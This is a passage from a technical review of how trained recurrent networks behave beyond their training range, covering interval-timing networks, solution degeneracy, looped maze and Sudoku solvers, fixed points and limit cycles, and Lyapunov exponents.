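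1. Run the network without input from a starting state. Record each state it visits as a node, together with its output, and connect successive nodes.
2. At the points where the task allows a pulse, apply one and record the state that follows. For interval reproduction, this means one Ready pulse and one Set pulse in each trial.
3. From each of those states, run the network without input until it repeats a cycle or almost stops. This run forms a new branch.
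4. Compare the new branch with the existing ones and join them where they converge.
5. Simplify the graph by applying a list of local rules, each of which removes redundant nodes from a group of up to four.

The fourth step needs a criterion for convergence. For two states on different branches, Turner and colleagues compute

score = 2 × distance between the states / sum of their speeds

where the speed is the length of the network's next step. Two states that are 0.02 apart and each move 0.1 per step score 0.2, meaning that the gap is a fifth of a typical step. If a run of successive pairs all score below a threshold, the branches have converged. The researcher sets the threshold, and a lower one gives a more detailed graph.

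In the finished graph, each node stands for a region of state space with one output and one set of possible pasts and futures under the task's inputs. Some edges stand for the dynamics without input and others for pulses. A node with an edge back to itself can represent a limit cycle. The graph resembles an extracted automaton, but the researchers obtain it by following the network's motion instead of dividing the state space into cells. It also includes what happens when the network runs without input for longer than it ever did in training.

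The graph omits durations, so a network that always waited 35 steps after the Set pulse could have the same graph as one that reproduced the interval correctly. Turner and colleagues accept this because the graphs still separate the main kinds of solution. The algorithm applies only pulses that the task allows, so the graph may also omit states that the network would reach after other pulses, such as a second Ready pulse.

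Most of the 400 networks for each task had one of a few common types of graph. Four types covered 93% of the networks on interval reproduction and 88% on interval discrimination, and the eight most common types covered 69% on delayed discrimination. So the networks do differ in kind, but one could cover most of them by analysing each common type once.

Changing the network's design changed which types were common. On interval reproduction, five types covered 87% of the GRUs, and five covered 87% of the LSTMs. The most common type among the GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 simple networks, although some other types appeared in all three designs.

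### Explaining a failure and predicting it

These graphs account well for the networks' errors, but they mostly explain them after the fact. Turner and colleagues build each graph by running the network for a very long time without input. Testing the network on an interval longer than 50 steps is much the same, because the network runs for longer without input before the Set pulse. If the graph shows a Go output before the Set pulse, and the network then responds too early in the test, the simulation used to build the graph already contained that error.

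This kind of summary usefully reduces many runs to a few nodes and shows that premature answers in two different networks have the same cause. But it can't count as a successful forecast, because nobody could have drawn the graph before seeing the behaviour it describes.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether activity on familiar trials alone is enough to identify a network's graph. From the stretches without input in the training trials, they measured features such as how sharply the path curves, how fast the state is moving at the end, how that speed compares with the speed at the start, and the angle between the paths in the two intervals. They used these features to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 90% of the networks and then predict the graphs of the other 10%. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

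They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the proportion of correct predictions and c is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each type occurs and how often the classifier predicts it. Perfect prediction gives 1. Always guessing the most common type gives 0, so kappa already includes the obvious baseline. If c were 0.3, for example, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that about 62% of the predictions were right.

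Turner and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.46 for delayed discrimination and 0.45 for interval discrimination. For interval reproduction, it was 0.61 with GRU networks and 0.52 with LSTMs. Predictions for the simple networks on interval reproduction were also better than chance, and the classifier tended to confuse the two most common types, whose dynamics are similar until the Go pulse. On interval discrimination, it could distinguish networks with limit cycles from those without.

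A network's activity on familiar inputs therefore contains some information about how it will behave on unfamiliar ones, but far from enough to be sure about any one network. The forecasts are also coarse. They give the type of graph, which omits durations, but not the interval at which a given network will start to fail. The classifier could learn the connection only because the researchers had simulated hundreds of other networks past the trained range.

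For an artificial network, running the long trials would be quicker and more accurate than forecasting from familiar activity, but Turner and colleagues had neuroscience in mind. A neuroscientist who records from an animal during a task can't easily find out how its brain would behave in the long run, so such a forecast may be the best available.

### A task on which the networks agree

The same paper contains evidence against wide variety among networks. Turner and colleagues trained networks on the context task that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used, and all of them formed an approximate line attractor. They then gave the networks five input sequences, each designed to add up to zero, so any nonzero final output was an error. The networks all made the same kind of error, though its size varied a lot, even between networks with very low training error.

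Turner and colleagues also linearised each network around one point on its line attractor and took five measurements, including the length of the selection vector, the alignment of the input weights with the line, the second-largest eigenvalue, and how accurately one could recover an input three steps later. The measurements correlated only weakly with one another, and they found no significant correlation between the measurements and the errors.

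This is a problem for the dynamical description because all the networks had the mechanism expected from fixed-point analysis, yet standard measurements of that mechanism did not predict which networks would make larger errors. The choice of measurements may partly explain this. The five measurements do not include the largest eigenvalue, which determines how fast a stored total decays or grows, or the drift speed at other points along the line. Ságodi and colleagues were able to bound their networks' errors using the maximum drift speed over the whole slow manifold. The published measurements do not show whether the same quantity would rank these networks correctly.

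With longer training, the training error fell in steps. The spread of the errors on the five sequences also narrowed at each step, but it always stayed much larger than the spread in training error.

Turner and colleagues don't know why some tasks allow several kinds of solution and others apparently only one, but they conjecture that it depends on when a task requires an informative output. The tasks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues require one at every moment, whereas those of Turner and colleagues require one only at the end of the trial. A network that must output its running total at every step has to keep the total in a form that it can always read out, while a network that only has to produce an output at the end can do anything before then, as long as the final output is right. The two-unit network is the clearest case, because training constrains its output at only one instant.

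### What makes networks more alike

Nobody has tested that conjecture directly, but a larger experiment varied several other factors that might matter. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) call the variety of solutions among networks that do equally well in training "solution degeneracy". They trained 3,400 simple tanh networks on four tasks: multi-bit memory, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random initial weights.

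Huang and colleagues measured variation between networks at three levels. They compared dynamics on familiar trials by fitting a linear model to each network's activity over time and measuring how much the fitted models differed after the best possible rotation. They compared weights by measuring the distance between the weight matrices after matching their units as closely as possible. To compare behaviour outside training, they doubled the length of the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in the other tasks, then took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' losses.

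| Change | Dynamics on familiar trials | Weights | Losses at doubled duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

They made tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay and, in another version, required the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. This extra output gave the networks additional line attractors and made their dynamics and losses more alike. The result is broadly consistent with Turner and colleagues' conjecture, since a more demanding output leaves less freedom, but the extra demand concerned what the network had to report, not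 how often.

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's hidden states instead of relying on its initial random ones. Huang and colleagues controlled it by scaling down the network's output, which forces training to change the hidden states more. This is the most important factor for predicting unfamiliar behaviour. With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more similar on familiar trials, but their losses varied more on longer trials. In their blog post about the work, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) count among the main lessons that similar dynamics in training need not lead to consistent behaviour outside it.

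Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because stronger feature learning also raised the average loss on longer trials. Some of the extra variety may only reflect these larger errors. If every network's loss became ten times larger, the standard deviation would too, although the networks would differ no more than before in relative terms. A small standard deviation also doesn't mean that the networks are right, since 50 networks that all fail in the same way would have one.

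The result for size is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply an analysis of one network to others. It held in all four tasks when the researchers kept the strength of feature learning constant. Without that control, larger networks tend to learn fewer features, which can make their dynamics more varied. The networks were modest in size, mostly 64 to 256 units, with a finer series from 32 to 512 units on the three-bit memory task.

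### Solutions that ordinary training avoids

When thousands of trained networks have the same fixed points, the task may permit no other solution, or training may favour one solution among many. The three-bit memory task is useful for testing these explanations because it requires a correct output at every step, and networks trained on it nearly always develop the same eight attractors.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from trained 64-unit networks of this kind and gradually changes their weights along directions in which the task loss is nearly flat, keeping the loss below 0.01 throughout. Undirected walks produced networks whose dynamics differed from the original about as much as those of independently trained networks do. Walks steered away from the original dynamics produced larger differences with less change to the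 weights. The task therefore permits very different dynamics, and a network of this size can reach them while performing well at every step.

So the uniformity must come largely from training. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain the preference in a case simple enough to solve. A linear network receives a pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. As in Turner and colleagues' two-unit task, the output at any other time doesn't matter. The solution with the smallest weights stores z as activity along a single direction, where it hardly decays, much like a line attractor. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution. A network that minimises its total activity instead passes the signal along a chain of units that amplifies it, so that it peaks around the time of the answer.

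No test at the trained delay τ could tell the two kinds of network apart, but we can calculate from their weights alone what each does at twice that delay. If τ is 10 and the persistent network's recurrent weight along its one direction is 0.99, the stored value decays at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, so the output at time 20 is still about 90% of z. In a simple chain of ten units, where the pulse enters at the far end and each unit's activity decays at a rate of 1, the output at time t is proportional to t⁹e⁻ᵗ. At time 20 it is about 2% of z.

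Qian and Pehlevan also found that the networks with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise. This is because the amplification acts on errors as well as on the signal.

In earlier work, *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to avoid the usual solution. They first trained a reference network on a task, then trained a second network with an extra penalty. The penalty increases with how accurately a linear formula can predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. Before computing it, they removed the part of the activity that produces the output, because any two networks that do the task correctly must share that part. If the penalty instead measured how well the reference network's activity predicts the second network's, the second network could contain a full copy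 of the usual solution and still reduce the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. They trained a third network to differ from both.

They applied this to the context task, the three-bit memory and an angle-memory task, and compared the resulting networks with 40 ordinary ones for each task. On the context task, the alternative networks oscillated instead of using a line of slow points. On the angle task, they had no ring attractor, and the first stored the angle in a direction that rotated during the delay. On the three-bit memory, the first alternative had no attracting fixed points at its output states. The second had a fixed point for each of the eight memories, but all eight were unstable. Both networks' outputs had slight but noticeable imperfections.

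Qian and Pehlevan then tested all the networks with more noise, and with longer trials or longer memory periods. The ordinary networks were usually better under familiar conditions. Outside them, the results were mixed:

- On the context task, the second alternative was moderately better than the ordinary networks at high noise, and it remained robust when trials were longer.
- On the three-bit memory, most networks performed almost identically, and the second alternative had a moderate advantage at high noise.
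- On the angle task, the first alternative was significantly better when both the noise and the share of time spent remembering were high, and significantly worse when that share was low. The second alternative was never better than the ordinary networks.

These comparisons are between single alternative networks and a population, so some of the differences may be peculiar to those networks. But the alternatives are not just the usual solution in different coordinates, because changing coordinates would not change the behaviour.

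On the three-bit task, networks with no attracting fixed point for a stored memory did about as well as the others on longer trials, although fixed points alone would suggest that they lose the memory. There are two possible explanations. If pulses keep arriving at the trained rate, a longer trial contains more pulses but no longer waits between them, so it hardly tests how long a memory lasts. Alternatively, each memory could sit on its own attracting cycle, which a search for fixed points would miss. A long run without any pulses would distinguish the two, since the stored bits would fade in the first case and survive in the second.

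## Running a network for longer on harder problems

A longer trial gives a stored memory more time to fade, but extra steps are meant to help some networks. These networks receive a whole problem at once, such as the image of a maze, and apply the same block of layers to it repeatedly. They can apply the block more times on a harder problem, much as a person who can solve small mazes solves a large one by taking longer.

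The problem x stays the same throughout, so each problem has a single update map, h(t+1) = F(h(t), x). Fixed-point analysis suits this case best because nobody has to choose which input to hold constant.

### From small mazes to large ones

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues trained such networks on mazes of 9×9 pixels. The hidden state has 128 numbers for each pixel. The block consists of convolutional layers, which compute a pixel's new values from the 3×3 square around it. These layers use the same weights everywhere, so the network accepts an image of any size. With five such layers, information can travel at most five pixels per iteration. A path through a 59×59 maze can be almost 1,800 pixels long, so passing information along its corridors could take 360 iterations, while training used at most 30.

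Earlier networks of this kind often got worse when they ran for much longer than in training, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration. The second is to run the network for a random number of iterations, then train it to reach the solution from the resulting state in another random number of iterations. This discourages the network from learning behaviour that depends on how many iterations have passed.

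With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. Of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels, they solved 74 exactly and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. They also solved some mazes of 801×801 pixels, using 20,000 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that these networks converge to a fixed point at the solution. To test this, they disturbed networks that had solved a 13×13 maze. When they replaced the whole hidden state with zeros after 50 iterations, the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they replaced it with the hidden state from a different maze, the networks returned to the solution of their input maze. The change in the hidden state between iterations also appeared to shrink toward zero with recall, but it exploded without recall.

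### The same end state from any start

To recover from another maze's hidden state, a network must have a fixed point at the solution and be able to reach it from far away. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) focus on this property in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent on a problem if it converges to the same limiting behaviour, which can be a fixed point or a cycle, from every starting state.

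The rule h(t+1) = (h(t) + x)/2 is path independent because it converges to x from any starting state. With h(t+1) = h(t) + x, the result depends on the starting state and the number of steps, so this rule is path dependent. Path independence also explains why recall matters. Without recall, the update map does not include x, so every problem has the same map and a path-independent network would end in the same state for all of them.

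To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Run the network from a state of all zeros on problem A, and separately on problem B, and record both end states.
2. Run it on problem A again, this time starting from the end state for B.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two end states for A, and average this over many problems.

A score of 1 means the end states point in the same direction. Across many trained networks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy when the networks ran long enough. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 was right 87% of the time from the usual starting state, but a search for bad starting states reduced its accuracy to zero. A network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100% under the same search.

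The correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers also retrained 12 networks on prefix sums, a version of the parity task with one answer for each bit of the string. Starting half the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy on harder problems, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalizing networks for reaching the same end state lowered both. This is good evidence of a causal link, though varying the number of iterations also directly trains a network to run for different lengths of time. Some networks trained with very few iterations did badly when run for that number but reached perfect accuracy when run for many more.

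Anil and colleagues also found that the score for a single problem helps to show whether the network's answer is right, even when the correct answer isn't known. But this works only if wrong answers depend on the starting state, because a network that reaches the same wrong state from every start is still perfectly path independent.

### Three ways to make a maze unfamiliar

In all these experiments, the harder mazes were simply larger. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) changed the mazes in other ways as well. They tested the best maze network from each group: DT-Net, from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues. PI-Net is an implicit network, meaning that a fixed point of its update map defines its output. A numerical solver looks for that fixed point. Each network has about 780,000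 parameters.

Both networks had trained on the same 50,000 mazes, all of the same size. In each maze, the start is at a dead end, so it has exactly one open neighbour, and there are no loops, so exactly one path leads from start to finish.

The earlier results held up on larger mazes with these features. Knutson and colleagues tested 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99, and DT-Net solved every one with 3,000 iterations. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 and less accurate beyond that. Its results after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations were identical, so running it longer would not have helped.

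Knutson and colleagues then let the start fall anywhere in the maze. On 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. These figures understate the problem, because some of the random starts were still at dead ends. In the first version of the study, from 2024, they grouped the mazes by how many open neighbours the start had and found that accuracy fell steadily as that number rose from one to four. The failure rate hardly changed with maze size. Some wrong answers were off by a pixel or two, and others lacked large parts of the path.

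Loops reduced accuracy more. Knutson and colleagues created them by removing each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a small probability p. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so about half the mazes still have no loop at p = 0.04. A 59×59 maze has 841, so only about one in 5,000 has no loop even at p = 0.01. Accuracy fell rapidly as p rose above zero, and iterations beyond the first 30 made no difference.

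DT-Net solves 99×99 mazes perfectly but often fails on 9×9 mazes whose start has two neighbours, even though the larger mazes look much less like its training data. How different an input looks from the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether the network can handle it.

### Telling a fixed point from a cycle

Knutson and colleagues also checked whether the networks converge to fixed points by running both for 3,400 iterations on mazes of the familiar kind and examining the last 400 hidden states.

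The simplest test is to measure the residual, the length of the network's latest step, which is zero at a fixed point. For DT-Net, the residual often settled at a constant above zero. This is ambiguous, because the residual is constant both when the state jumps back and forth between two points and when it moves round a circle in equal steps. Projecting the states onto three dimensions helps, but this can hide part of the motion, and inspecting hundreds of plots is tedious.

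They therefore used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method places a ball around each of the 400 states and increases the radius of all the balls together until they merge into one piece. Along the way, it counts the separate pieces and the loops that surround a hole, and keeps the counts that persist over a wide range of radii. For example, if the states form two tight clusters 3 units apart, the balls within each cluster soon merge, leaving two pieces until the radius reaches about 1.5. The numbers of pieces and loops are called the zeroth and first Betti numbers.

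The table gives the results for DT-Net on 100 mazes of each size.

| Limiting motion | Residual | Pieces | Loops | 9×9 | 19×19 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | falls to zero | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop | stays above zero | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | constant above zero | 2 | 0 | 79 | 88 | 98 |
| Two-loop cycle | oscillates above zero | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

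One 19×19 maze fits none of these rows. In a two-loop cycle, the state jumps between two separate loops as it moves around them. The 2024 version reports more of these cycles, up to 25 in 100 at some sizes, so the exact proportions are uncertain. In both versions, DT-Net usually ends in a two-point cycle, like the one-unit network with a weight of −2. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze.

DT-Net's answer is still right because many hidden states produce the same output. Both points of the cycle decode to the correct path, and training did not favor one over the other. A rule that stops the network when the residual falls below some threshold would never stop it, even though the output has long been correct. Anil and colleagues had already seen something similar in one of their networks, which ended in different limit cycles with two solvers and solved more than 99.9% of mazes with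 both.

Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between the type of limiting motion and accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because DT-Net made no errors on these mazes and PI-Net had only one type of motion, so neither network could show a correlation on its own. The comparison does show that a network can be perfectly accurate without reaching a fixed point, as DT-Net was, and that reaching one doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since PI-Net was sometimes wrong on the largest mazes. A better test would be to analyse DT-Net's motion on mazes with unusual starts, where it is often wrong.

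### Dead-end filling

When DT-Net made errors on mazes with loops, it left the loops in its answer. A standard procedure called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. It repeatedly fills in any open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless the cell is the start or the finish. In a maze without loops, this removes every side branch and leaves only the path. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure never removes it.

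Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong. This is one of the strongest results in support of describing a recurrent network as a program. Dead-end filling predicts DT-Net's incorrect answers pixel by pixel, whereas the obvious baseline, that DT-Net will keep solving mazes correctly, is wrong for practically every maze with a loop. The researchers had noticed the loops before they ran the comparison, but they couldn't have inferred tens of thousands of exact outputs from a few examples.

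The fixed-point account has no comparable success here. On a maze with a loop, it predicts at most that the output will stop changing, which is correct, but not what the output will be.

Dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze wherever the start is, because extra branches at the start are dead ends too, but DT-Net gets 28% of the 9×9 mazes with random starts wrong. One possible reason is that the start had only one neighbour in every training maze, so the network never had to remove a branch that began there. That would explain surplus branches but not missing parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in these failures.

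Ordinary dead-end filling also doesn't explain the recovery that Bansal and colleagues observed, because it never reopens a cell. If it began with cells filled in from a different maze, some of them would permanently block the correct path. The trained networks with recall discard the wrong state and solve the maze, as an attractor-based account predicts.

For PI-Net the evidence is less clear. Its answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing, so few matched exactly.

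Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops are a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Removing the dead ends and finding the shortest path give the same answer on every training maze, and DT-Net then competently removes dead ends on mazes where this gives the wrong answer. One could object that the task is partly at fault because, as the 2024 version notes, the training task was to find the unique path, and a maze with a loop may not have one. A person would probably reinterpret the request and look for any path, or the shortest. Neither goal misgeneralization nor this objection explains the failures from unusual starts, where the correct path is still unique and dead-end filling would find it.

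### Retraining on mazes with loops

If the network learned dead-end filling because the training mazes had no loops, adding loops should force it to learn something else. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes with different values of p. They also trained IT-Net, a simpler implicit network that they used in place of PI-Net, and an ordinary network with 30 separate layers, which can't run for longer.

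Raising p from 0 to 0.01 in training improved accuracy by a surprisingly large amount across the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. At p = 0.01, about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop. The researchers suspect that DT-Net switched to imitating a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops. But they couldn't identify it, because the outputs of the retrained networks no longer matched a recognisable procedure.

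The retrained networks also extrapolated less well to larger mazes. DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but this ability declined as the training mazes included more loops. The copy with the narrowest training data was therefore the easiest to describe as a program and the best at large mazes, but the others were right more often overall, so a clean algorithm found in a network may not be the one that was wanted.

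IT-Net also solved mazes with loops better than DT-Net did, although both were trained on the same kind of loop-free mazes.

### Unfinished, trapped or unstable

More recent networks apply the same idea to Sudoku. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, refines a hidden state over a series of identical segments. Its training method adjusts each segment separately instead of tracing an error back through the whole series. The justification for this shortcut assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point, meaning that the network stops changing its state once it has found the answer.

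Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption that a network keeps the solution once it reaches it. This was true on very hard puzzles like those used in training. But on puzzles that were unfamiliar because they were too easy, with only one row or even one cell left to fill in, the network was stable only about 75% of the time. It often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell. Someone who thought of the network as a Sudoku-solving program would have expected it to be more reliable on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones.

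Adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing numbers filled in, removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard test set from 55.0% to 59.9%. Most of the remaining failures on hard puzzles therefore had some other cause.

The error often stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. In other cases the network failed because its state converged to a false fixed point, one whose output was wrong. Ren and Liu examined a puzzle with both a correct and a false fixed point by starting the network from many states on a plane through the two. A clear boundary divided the plane. From the correct point's side, the network reached the solution in one or two segments, and from the other side it stayed near the false point for a long time or forever. The answer at the false point broke fewer rules than the answers at the states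 around it, so the network would have had to make its answer slightly worse before it could improve.

This suggests that a different start might rescue a failed attempt. Random changes to the hidden state tended to disrupt the network, so Ren and Liu changed the puzzle instead. They swapped digits, for example by writing every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, which leaves the logic unchanged. A vote over nine such versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Combining this with the simplified puzzles and ten saved copies of the network from different points in training gave 96.9%. Voting can help whenever errors vary between attempts, so the gain alone doesn't prove that false fixed points caused the errors. It does show that the network's method depends on which digit is which, whereas a sensible Sudoku algorithm's would not. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports results consistent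 with Ren and Liu's account on a related network.

Running a network for longer doesn't help if it is trapped at a false fixed point, but it can help if the network hasn't finished computing. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two Tiny Recursive Models, simplified successors of the HRM, on 1,000 hard Sudokus and found that more than two thirds of their apparent failures were unfinished computations. When the networks ran for 512 steps instead of the usual 16, the share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other.

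In both networks, the hidden state kept changing substantially until the puzzle was solved, then nearly stopped. In the first network, 859 of the 875 solved puzzles stayed solved, and the network lost the solutions to the other 16 but found them again by step 512. On the puzzles this network never solved, its state kept changing to the end, so these failures don't look like cases of a false fixed point. Ren and Liu also describe failures in which the state wanders. Extra steps may help with those, but a state trapped at a false fixed point needs a new start.

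The amount of motion indicates whether a computation has finished, but it is of limited use for predicting whether the network will solve a puzzle. At step 16, the puzzles that the network would solve later looked much like those it would never solve. A state that has stopped moving doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because it could be at a false fixed point.

Krishna and colleagues also computed the networks' Jacobians. Once a puzzle was solved, a small deviation in the direction of the state's own motion typically shrank to about 0.3 of its size or less in one step, while a deviation in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. Both can happen around a stable state, as in the two-unit linear system where a disturbance grows tenfold before fading. Such disturbances died away within 16 steps in the first network but lasted longer in the second. The networks are therefore stable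 after solving a puzzle, but deviations don't shrink at every step, as they would need to for this stability to guarantee correct behaviour forever.

*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) proposes building contraction into the network so that its state always converges to a unique fixed point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also treats stable fixed points as desirable, in language models that repeat a block of layers. Convergence to a unique fixed point would rule out other attractors and make extra steps safe, but the answer could still be wrong, as PI-Net's errors on large mazes illustrate. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear whether enforcing contraction limits what a network can learn.

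### How long settling takes

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, used a dynamical description of the network near a solution to forecast how long its state takes to settle. They studied the HRM, whose state spirals in towards a solution, and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, whose state jumps from side to side as it approaches one. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stops when its state has settled.

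In both networks, one oscillating component of the deviation often decays more slowly than the rest. It keeps disturbing the other components, so the whole state settles at that component's rate. If the slow component shrinks by 10% per step, it takes 66 steps to fall to a thousandth of its original size, while components that halve at each step would take only ten on their own.

Park and Rusch used the Jacobian at the solution to predict how the rest of the state would respond if they halved or removed the slow component once, and how many fewer steps the network would need after its removal. They then made the change and let the network continue without further intervention. They fitted nothing to these runs, but their predictions closely matched the measurements. The method applies only once the state is close to a solution, so it can't be used to predict whether the network will find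 one.

When Park and Rusch kept suppressing the oscillation in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell. The oscillation may therefore be part of the computation at that stage, even though later it only delays the end.

### A fixed point that keeps moving

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a recurrent network from 2025, has an attracting fixed point at almost every step, but its state never settles at one. It classifies an image in 50 steps, called ticks. Its answer comes from a memory that holds, for many pairs of neurons, a running average of the product of their activities. The memory also determines which parts of the image the network attends to next, so the update map changes from tick to tick.

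In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) froze the memory and the neurons' recent history at a given tick and applied the resulting map repeatedly. In a version of the CTM trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The largest eigenvalue there was typically about 0.15 in absolute value, so the attraction is strong. Another 3,456 runs, started from random states and from the states for other images, all ended at the same fixed points, so Hannagan found no second basin.

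In normal operation, the fixed point moves before the state can settle, so the state is on average 41.4 units from the current fixed point and only 5.9 from the previous one. A short calculation gives similar distances. Each tick shrinks the state's distance to the fixed point to about 11% of what it was, and the fixed point then moves by about 37 units. If the fixed point keeps moving in the same direction, the state ends each tick at a distance e from the point it was approaching, where e = 0.11 × (37 + e). This puts the state 4.6 units from the previous fixed point and 41.6 from the current one.

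An untrained CTM also has attracting fixed points, with even smaller eigenvalues, so the attraction comes with the architecture and doesn't show that the CTM has learned to solve problems by converging. Much of what the trained network does is also the same for every image. The average path of the fixed point accounts for 77% of its squared motion per tick, and giving each image the attention instructions computed for another one reduced accuracy by only 7%. Hannagan concludes from this dynamical analysis that the network uses a single strategy for all images, which is close to a description of a program.

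Hannagan also held the neurons' state constant from a chosen tick onwards while the memory continued to accumulate. Accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28% when the state stopped changing after tick 4, and to 2 or 3% when it stopped after tick 10 or 20. The answer depends on the variety of states along the path, and a constant state adds the same products to the average at every tick. The study covers only familiar images and the 50 ticks used in training, but it suggests that if a CTM's state came to rest in a longer run, each further tick would probably make its answer worse. In the maze networks, by contrast, a state that has settled on the right answer can stay there for thousands of iterations without harm.

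## Regimes that the training data never visited

It is easy to check whether a maze network has found the path. It is harder to check a network that imitates a physical or biological system, such as a spiking neuron or convection in the atmosphere, because researchers often want it to show what the system would do under conditions that nobody has recorded. After training, such a network takes its own predictions as input, so its long-term behaviour depends on its attractors. Researchers then have to establish separately what the network does under the new conditions and whether the real system would do the same.

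### Lyapunov exponents and bifurcation diagrams

Many of the imitated systems are chaotic, so even a perfect copy soon diverges from the original if it starts from a slightly different state. Researchers therefore compare long-term properties instead of individual predictions. One is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, with a small gap growing in proportion to e^(λt).

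For a network with one unit, the Lyapunov exponent is the average of ln |J| along a run, where J is the Jacobian at each state visited. The one-unit memory at rest has J = 0.17, which gives an exponent of about −1.8. Kolen's doubling rule has an exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with several units has one exponent for each direction, and the largest matters most. The largest exponent is negative at an attracting fixed point and zero on a continuous-time limit cycle, where a shift along the loop neither grows nor shrinks. If it is positive and the state stays bounded, the network is chaotic.

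Cestnik and Abel (2019), in *Inferring the dynamics of oscillatory systems using recurrent neural networks*, estimate the largest exponent from pairs of runs.

1. Run the network until it settles on its attractor.
2. Start a second run from a state at a small distance δ from the first.
3. Advance both for a short time, measure the new gap Δ, and record ln(Δ/δ) divided by that time.
4. Move the second state back to distance δ without changing the direction of the gap, and return to step 3.

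The average of the recorded values approaches the largest exponent, because the fastest-growing direction soon dominates the gap. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, compute all the exponents from the Jacobians instead. They multiply the Jacobians along a run of T steps and take (1/T) ln σᵢ, where σᵢ are the singular values of the product (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions). For one of their systems, they discard the first 3,000 steps and use the next 3,000. They make the tracked directions perpendicular again every 50 steps, because otherwise they would all turn towards the fastest-growing one.

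A bifurcation diagram shows how long-term behaviour changes with a parameter, here the constant input. For each of many input values, one runs the network until it settles and plots the values it keeps returning to, usually the peaks if it oscillates. A simple oscillation gives one point above that input. After a period-doubling bifurcation, the oscillation repeats every second turn and gives two points. Chaos gives a smear of points, sometimes interrupted by narrow ranges of input where the motion is regular.

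The diagram shows only the attractors that the runs reach. The one-unit memory has two attractors for inputs between about −0.53 and +0.53, so its diagram should have two branches there. If every run starts from a positive state, the diagram will miss part of the lower branch.

### When the data come from one basin

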